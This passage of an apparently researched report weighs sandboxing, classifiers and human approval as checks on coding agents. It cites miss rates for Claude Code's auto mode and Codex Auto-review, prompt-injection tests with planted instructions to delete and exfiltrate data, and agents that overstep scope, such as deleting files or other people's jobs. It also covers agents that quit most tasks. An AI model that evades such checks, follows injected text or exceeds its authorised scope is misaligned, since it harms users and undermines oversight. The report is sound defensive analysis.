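The fallback can lose much more than it can save. It saves at most 1.4 cents per action compared with the better of the two fixed rules, when *L* is about $2.20. If the developer misjudges the stakes and *L* is really $500, the fallback costs 88 cents more per action than always isolating.

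A less accurate confidence score narrows the range of losses for which using the sandbox only when confidence is low is the cheapest choice. In one test, Speculative Uncertainty flagged 72% of failing actions and 14% of working ones. With those rates, the range would be only about $0.45 to $6.80, assuming harm is as easy to predict as an error message.

Scoring also costs money and takes time. If it adds half a cent per action, the original range shrinks to about $1 to $7. Speculative Uncertainty takes about 100 milliseconds per step on a data-centre graphics processor, or 5 seconds over 50 actions. *AgentBound* (2025) reports that sandboxing a tool server added at most about 0.4 seconds, and only when the server started. When a session can keep one sandbox open, scoring every action may therefore add more delay than using the sandbox throughout.

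Some scores take far more computation. When Zhao and colleagues used predictions to block risky actions, office-style tasks took 6.3 times as many tokens as with no check. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but the task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2.

### What agents do when confidence is low

Researchers have tested several ways for an agent to respond to low confidence, and in most of them it thinks again, asks for help or stops. Running the action in a sandbox is at most one of the options.

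Grotov and Malykh's system blocks an action when its confidence score is low and has the agent plan again. If the score stays low after a set number of attempts, the agent drops the action. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, this cut the share of actions that returned errors from 21% to 15% and reduced token use by 14%. The agent also solved fewer tasks, 44% instead of 49%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly due to chance. On a set of data analysis tasks, errors fell from 14% to 6%, and the success rate barely changed.

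Given those error rates, about four in ten of the blocked actions on SWE-bench Verified would have worked. Sandboxing should work better than blocking for these false alarms, because a harmless command can still run and return its result. But the experiment doesn't show whether the score would catch dangerous commands. Grotov and Malykh trained it to predict whether a tool call finishes without an error, so uploading the user's private keys would count as a success if the upload finished without one.

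In *ReDAct*, a cheap model makes most decisions and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this in text-based simulations of household tasks and grid mazes, where one wrong step, such as walking into lava, can ruin the attempt. On the household tasks, a mid-sized model succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when it could defer to GPT-5.2 based on perplexity, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. The agent deferred only about 15% of its decisions.

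That is a good result for a signal that takes little compute, but random deferral to GPT-5.2 did nearly as well, reaching 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the better model some of the time, and only about four points came from using confidence to choose when. Any test of a confidence-based sandbox should include the same comparison. If isolating a random 10% of actions prevents almost as much harm as isolating the 10% with the lowest confidence, the confidence score adds very little.

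In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) used no numerical score and instead told agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. They tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. On a scale from 0 to 3, this instruction raised the average safety rating by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17.

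Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety rating rose from 1.02 to 2.23, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 quit 12% and improved from 1.80 to 2.13. The three Llama models quit less than 9% and hardly improved. Every scenario leaves out something the agent needs to know, so quitting is often the right choice. In ordinary work, where most requests are clear enough, an agent that quit so readily would be much less useful.

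A sandbox would not have been a good substitute in many of these scenarios. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a building, but it's unclear which Alice Smith the user means, so the agent has to ask. Running the command in isolation wouldn't reveal the right person, and a sandbox can't contain the result once the real lock has accepted the command. In the formula, *r* is close to zero, so isolation isn't worth using however doubtful the action is.

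*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) comes closest to using a sandbox as a response to doubt. Its system keeps a list of plausible explanations of the situation and allows an action only if it would be safe under all of them. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder that it remembers as holding temporary files, but someone may since have put shared results there. Deletion would then be harmful, so the system first gathers evidence, for example by checking who owns the folder or running the command in a sandbox. If it still can't settle the question, it waits, asks a person or gives up.

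In a simulation, acting on the most plausible explanation did harm in 41.2% of cases. *SafeCommit* reduced this to 2.6% and completed 97.4% of tasks, with about one check for every two tasks. Without the checks, it was just as safe but completed only 44.7%. This difference is encouraging for the idea of trying a doubtful action in isolation.

But the simulation's conditions were favorable. Each case had only three to six possible explanations, and in the main test the true one was always among those proposed. When Akewar and Ranjan left out the true explanation about 10% of the time, harm rose to 10.1%. A real agent could easily fail to consider that a folder's purpose has changed.

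DreamGuard checks for danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find a confidential internal file, move it to a shared workspace and then create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. After every action, DreamGuard's network updates a compact summary of the run and predicts immediate and growing risk. DreamGuard then allows the next action, blocks it, or holds it before it runs if the evidence of danger is weak or gradually accumulating.

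Scoring takes about 25 milliseconds per action, so it would add little to a sandbox's overhead. Setting the thresholds is harder. Lin and colleagues set them using safe runs from one benchmark, where the system later raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs and caught 96.3% of unsafe ones. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs and caught 76.9% of unsafe ones. A company that used the same thresholds for a different kind of work could therefore isolate far more actions than planned. In a live test with GPT-5.1, the system reached a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%, the best balance among the systems compared.

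### A missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested sandboxing triggered by low confidence from start to finish. Akewar and Ranjan list comparisons with ordinary confidence scores and with containment as future work.

Yan's transactional sandbox is the most similar in structure because it saves a restore point only before commands labelled "uncertain". But that label depends on the kind of command, not on the agent's confidence. Yan also didn't compare the design with saving a restore point before every command.

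A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks under four conditions, with no actions isolated, all actions isolated, only low-confidence actions isolated, and an equal share of actions isolated at random. It would have to measure damage outside the sandbox, tasks finished and money spent. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so the test would need either a very large number of runs or tasks designed to provoke them.

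### Confident mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can be confident and wrong. The agent that deleted 48,000 files had misunderstood what the folders were, so it had no obvious reason to doubt the deletion. A system that used the sandbox only when the agent's confidence was low could well have let the deletion run outside it.

Some evidence suggests that this happens with smaller failures too. Grotov and Malykh found that, compared with successful actions, failing ones came with more uncertainty while the agent was reasoning but less while it was writing the command. Piatrashyn and colleagues found nearly the opposite in household tasks, where uncertainty about the action was the best sign of a wrong step. The two experiments used different tasks and measured uncertainty differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a rule such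 as "isolate when the command looks uncertain" will work in one setting because it worked in another.

Mao argues that a confident wrong action can also make later steps look safer, because it can return misleading output that raises the agent's apparent confidence in the next step. For example, an agent that reads the wrong configuration file may find everything it expected there.

An attacker can make this worse with a prompt injection that gives the agent a clear instruction and a plausible reason for it, so the agent's text may show no sign of doubt. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, acting on the most plausible explanation did harm in 24.1% of cases where a memory was out of date and in 62.5% of cases where an attacker had planted it. They designed the planted memories to look convincing, so the exact figures mean little, but real attackers would do the same.

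In the earlier calculation, if such an attacker makes the score flag harmful actions no more often than harmless ones, the fallback is not useful at any cost of harm. Never isolating is then cheapest when a harmful action costs less than about $2.20, and always isolating is cheapest when it costs more.

Better models may not make low confidence a more reliable signal for when to use a sandbox. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An agent that has found a way past a restriction may be right to be confident that it will work.

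### Letting the consequences set a minimum

The usual answer is to set the minimum level of isolation by what an action could do, and to use confidence scores only to add protection. A script with access to ten years of accounts runs in a sandbox even if every score is perfect. If a score is low, the harness can also save a restore point or ask the user a question.

A developer rarely knows whether an action has a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of doing harm, but can usually tell whether that harm could cost ten cents or thousands of dollars. When the possible loss is large, always isolating the action is the right choice across a wide range of probabilities.

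*SafeCommit* and DreamGuard could both be added to such a minimum, and Akewar and Ranjan say theirs should complement containment. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a confidence threshold for each level of impact. An uncertain summary can go ahead with a warning if someone can reverse it later, but an uncertain financial transfer can't. The design also applies fixed rules to any action that changes an outside system, whatever the model's confidence.

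Singh and Srinivasa provide some evidence for a fixed minimum level of isolation. In a follow-up of 80 runs, they used a scanner and a judge model to inspect each proposed action, and added a separate sandbox. In the runs they could score, the sandbox stopped the attacks that the scanner and judge had missed. Secrets still leaked through the approved service, as in the earlier trials. They couldn't score 12 runs because the judge had returned errors. Such errors are another reason not to make isolation depend on a score, since a harness that runs actions directly when the scorer fails would then have no protection.

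A safety rule can also ignore confidence. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that tracks a few facts about a file system, including whether the agent is in a protected folder, can write there and has confirmation. The researchers planted an instruction to delete production logs and email them out, and ran seven agents with the filter for 150 episodes each. None of the agents, most of which were based on small Qwen models, did anything unsafe.

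Even that perfect record only shows, with 95% confidence, that the average unsafe rate was below 0.29%. That upper limit is about 65 times the threshold for a $500 loss in the earlier example. The filter's advantage is that a persuasive instruction can't change what it measures, but it can still fail if its designers left an important fact off the list.

### Tiers by role and by risk

Several proposals sort agents' actions into tiers. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three for coding agents. Browsing a project needs only read access. Editing files, running tests and installing packages happen in an isolated workspace. Using credentials, publishing packages, changing version history and contacting the network require full access and a person's approval.

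*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual tools. A read-only tool has a low risk level, while tools that send, delete, share or pay have a medium or high one. The agent can't see a risky tool until the required authorisation is in place. For example, an agent summarising a contract would have no payment tool, so an injected instruction couldn't make it use one.

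Tiers can also depend on the agent's job. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) suggests giving agents roles, such as research analyst or data engineer, that limit what they can do. Within a role, the agent gets only the tools it needs for its current step. For example, while it adds up a bill, it has a calculator but can't send email. Companies can easily understand roles because they already use them for staff. But roles don't change when an agent reads something malicious, so an agent with the data engineer role has the same broad access before and after it opens a stranger's web page.

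*AgentKernel* (2026) tries to fix this by creating a new allowlist for each tool call, based on which agent is making the call, where its information came from and whether its memory contains untrusted material. An agent that has just read a public web page might lose the right to send email until it starts a clean task. This seems a better defence against prompt injection than confidence, because even an attacker who writes a convincing message can't easily change where it came from. But it could be annoying, since agents read outside material all the time.

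Other designs combine many signals. *ClawSentry* (2026) scores each action on the tool, the target, the command, recent behaviour in the session, how much the operator trusts the agent, and signs of prompt injection. Difficult cases go to a language model and then to a more thorough reviewer that can read files but not run commands. If that review fails, the action stays on hold. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler design that runs all generated code in a container and also requires a person's approval for code with a high estimated risk. Starting the container from scratch adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds.

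Some of these plans still use confidence. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes that when a laboratory robot's confidence falls below a preset level, it should either take readings only, ask a person to confirm, or switch to a safer mode. Limiting the robot this way makes sense when a mistake could spill a chemical, because restoring a snapshot would not undo the spill.

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) uses the term "dynamic containment" for the general idea of adjusting the level of isolation to the agent's behaviour and the assessed risk. It presents this as a research direction because a fixed sandbox is often too strict for one task and too loose for another. Adjusting the level seems reasonable as long as good behaviour can't lead the harness to remove isolation entirely.

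For a coding agent, a sensible combination might look like this:

| Action | Minimum protection | What low confidence could add |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Search the project's files | Read-only access to the project folder | A second search before the agent relies on the result |
| Run tests or install a package | A sandbox with a writable project folder | A restore point before the command |
| Delete or rewrite many files | A sandbox working on a copy | A review of the changes by a second model or a person |
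| Publish a package or send a payment | Approval by a person | A question to the user before the request for approval |

These tiers are easy to apply when each tool does one thing. But a shell can perform actions from every tier, and the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. A harness that sorts shell commands by their wording will make the kind of mistakes that ShellSieve found in most lists of forbidden commands. It is safer to give the shell the protection its worst command would need. For most coding agents, that means running every shell command in a sandbox, however confident the agent is.

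## Who decides when an action may leave the sandbox?

A person, a second AI model or a fixed rule can decide whether an action may leave the sandbox. An agent that runs every shell command in a sandbox will eventually need something the sandbox blocks, such as a package from the internet. Its request to run the command outside the sandbox or with wider access is called an escalation.

When people get many requests to let an action leave the sandbox, they judge them badly. Models have done much better in the AI companies' own tests, but they approve many unwanted actions when the user hasn't said clearly what the agent may touch.

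### One Codex request, from refusal to review

Suppose Codex is fixing a failing test and needs a package that isn't on the machine. It runs the install command, the sandbox blocks the download, and the error goes back to the model. The model can then send a request to run the same command outside the sandbox.

The user or the company may already have a rule for that command. For example, OpenAI (2026) lets its employees' agents view pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub without asking. If no rule covers the command, Codex stops and asks the user, who can approve it once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

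If the user has turned on Auto-review, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

If the reviewer approves, the install command runs. If it refuses, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must then find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

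*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

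An approval rate of 99% is weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on synthetic dangerous requests. It refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

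The false alarm rate is less clear. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% could be false alarms or dangerous requests that the users shouldn't have approved.

Auto-review checks only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, so an agent can ruin the project folder from inside the sandbox without triggering it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

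In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, whether or not a sandbox is present. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but the sandbox is still off by default. In that setup, no sandbox contains a dangerous command that the classifier misses.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow.
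- Edits to files in the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them with version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage takes the same material and produces written reasoning before allowing or blocking the action. Most actions pass the first stage, so the classifier delays them little.

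The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain a prompt injection. But without the results, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job abc123 from a list, the classifier can't check whose job it is. Codex's reviewer gets tool results, so it can check, but it is more exposed to prompt injection.

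When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A developer can use auto mode and the sandbox together. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, and the request goes through Claude Code's usual permission process. In auto mode, the classifier presumably reviews the request. Developers can also turn these retries off, so that only commands they have listed in advance can run outside the sandbox.

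### The results from March 2026

Anthropic published its first test results when it launched auto mode.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

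The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses out of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 were also all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

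Even with a 0.4% false positive rate, most of the classifier's blocks can be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. That is tolerable because a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once without interrupting the user.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

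### How carefully do people review?

Few people seem to review every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a workspace set up for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

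The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The results break down like this:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the testers would have stopped only six that the classifier missed. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

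The study has several weaknesses. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester got only one planted command, so the study doesn't show whether people become more careful after a scare. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than subtle overreach. Anthropic was also testing its own product while making it the default.

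Those weaknesses could easily change the size of the gap, but independent studies also suggest that people pay poor attention to what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. Heavier users may hear about more incidents and also approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

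*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while their approval rate for code written by people fell. Some of the rise could be justified trust in the agents, but because the reviewers also commented less, it looks more like habit.

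### Harm in real sessions

In real use between May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale; deleting rows from a production database is one example.

These percentages apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. For example, if the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, and six in each group were harmful, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% despite the equal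 number of harmful sessions.

In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against both companies' products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Without review, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added. Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

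### Why did an independent test find an 81% miss rate?

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests covering four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In a typical request, a user might ask the agent to clean up "the stale jobs" on a system where some of those jobs belong to other people.

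Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the researchers' answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81.0%) run. That is nearly five times Anthropic's figure of 17%, but the two tests measured very different things.

The most obvious difference is in the samples. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make mistakes likely, and they say the two rates aren't comparable.

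The 115 misses include 51 edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70.3%) and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. One job, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would be about 64%.

The answer key listed which items the agent was allowed to touch, based on details such as the owner and the ticket number. A language model then labeled each action by comparing it with the key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. A later study found that the requests often left out the rules in the key, although Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of each request.

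In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool results. For example, one request asked for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose, while the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

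Much of the 81% therefore probably reflects unclear requests. Unclear requests only partly justify the classifier's decisions, because Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden. By that standard, it should have blocked the deletion of someone else's files or at least made the agent ask the user. Real users also often write unclear requests.

In the newer test, Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. These rates don't reliably rank the products. Claude Code's rate is based on only 24 actions, and when Yang and colleagues repeated the decisions, the classifier approved 10 one time and 16 another. They also had Codex's reviewer judge commands that run inside the sandbox, which it doesn't normally review.

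Using a stronger model for the review didn't consistently help, but a clearer request did. Adding a statement of which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch cut miss rates on the same recorded actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents did all the tasks again with the statement, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

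The table shows how much the miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode depends on the test.

| Actions tested | Number | Share allowed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Overeager actions noticed in real work | 52 | 17% |
| Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests, including unreviewed edits | 142 | 81% |
| The same test, counting only actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% |
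| Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests, newer version | 24 | 54% |
| A repeat of the newer test with the permitted scope stated | 24 | 8% |

### How friction leads people to remove protection

Many people stop the interruptions by telling the agent not to ask again. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so the second kind of rule removes nearly as much protection as the first. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

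Some users turn the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of those sessions probably ran in a container or virtual machine, where skipping the prompts is more reasonable.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Others switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox.

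Failures in user review contributed to the file misuse in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

A strict check that people switch off can protect them less than a weaker one they leave on. Suppose one check stops 90% of dangerous actions but runs in only 60% of sessions, and another stops 80% but runs in 95%. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, the first check stops 54% of them and the second stops 76%.

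Auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. For Codex, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox when harmless requests keep coming up, for example by making one more folder writable or allowing only the exact command that runs the tests.

### When to refuse, use a classifier or ask a person

A fixed refusal makes most sense for actions that the task should never need and that nobody could undo, such as sending private keys to an unknown website. Ideally the refusal doesn't depend on a model. Claude Code's classifier now has a category of "hard denies", including data leaks, that it is never supposed to approve, but it still has to recognise the leak. A proxy can block a domain without judging what is being sent. OpenAI's internal setup blocks certain domains this way, and its staff can't override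 the limits that administrators set.

Refusing the request is also safest when an agent works overnight and has nobody to ask. The agent can skip the blocked step and report it in the morning.

A classifier is a better choice than a person when requests are frequent and mistakes are fairly easy to recover from, such as requests to download documentation or install a package the project already lists. A person who had to approve hundreds of these would soon stop reading them. The classifier will make mistakes, so it shouldn't be the only protection for anything the developer must not lose.

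A person should decide when a mistake would do serious damage and the right choice depends on something the agent can't look up, such as whether a colleague still needs a database. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

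Permission requests have to be rare, and they should show what will happen. A list of the 300 files that a command would delete is more useful than the command. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people engage when they have a real decision to make, although plans may also be wrong more often. In OpenAI's snapshot, only three of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user, which is few enough for someone to read each one properly.

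Developers can also prevent many of these requests by stating the limits at the start, as in "delete old experiment files, but only mine and only in the test environment".
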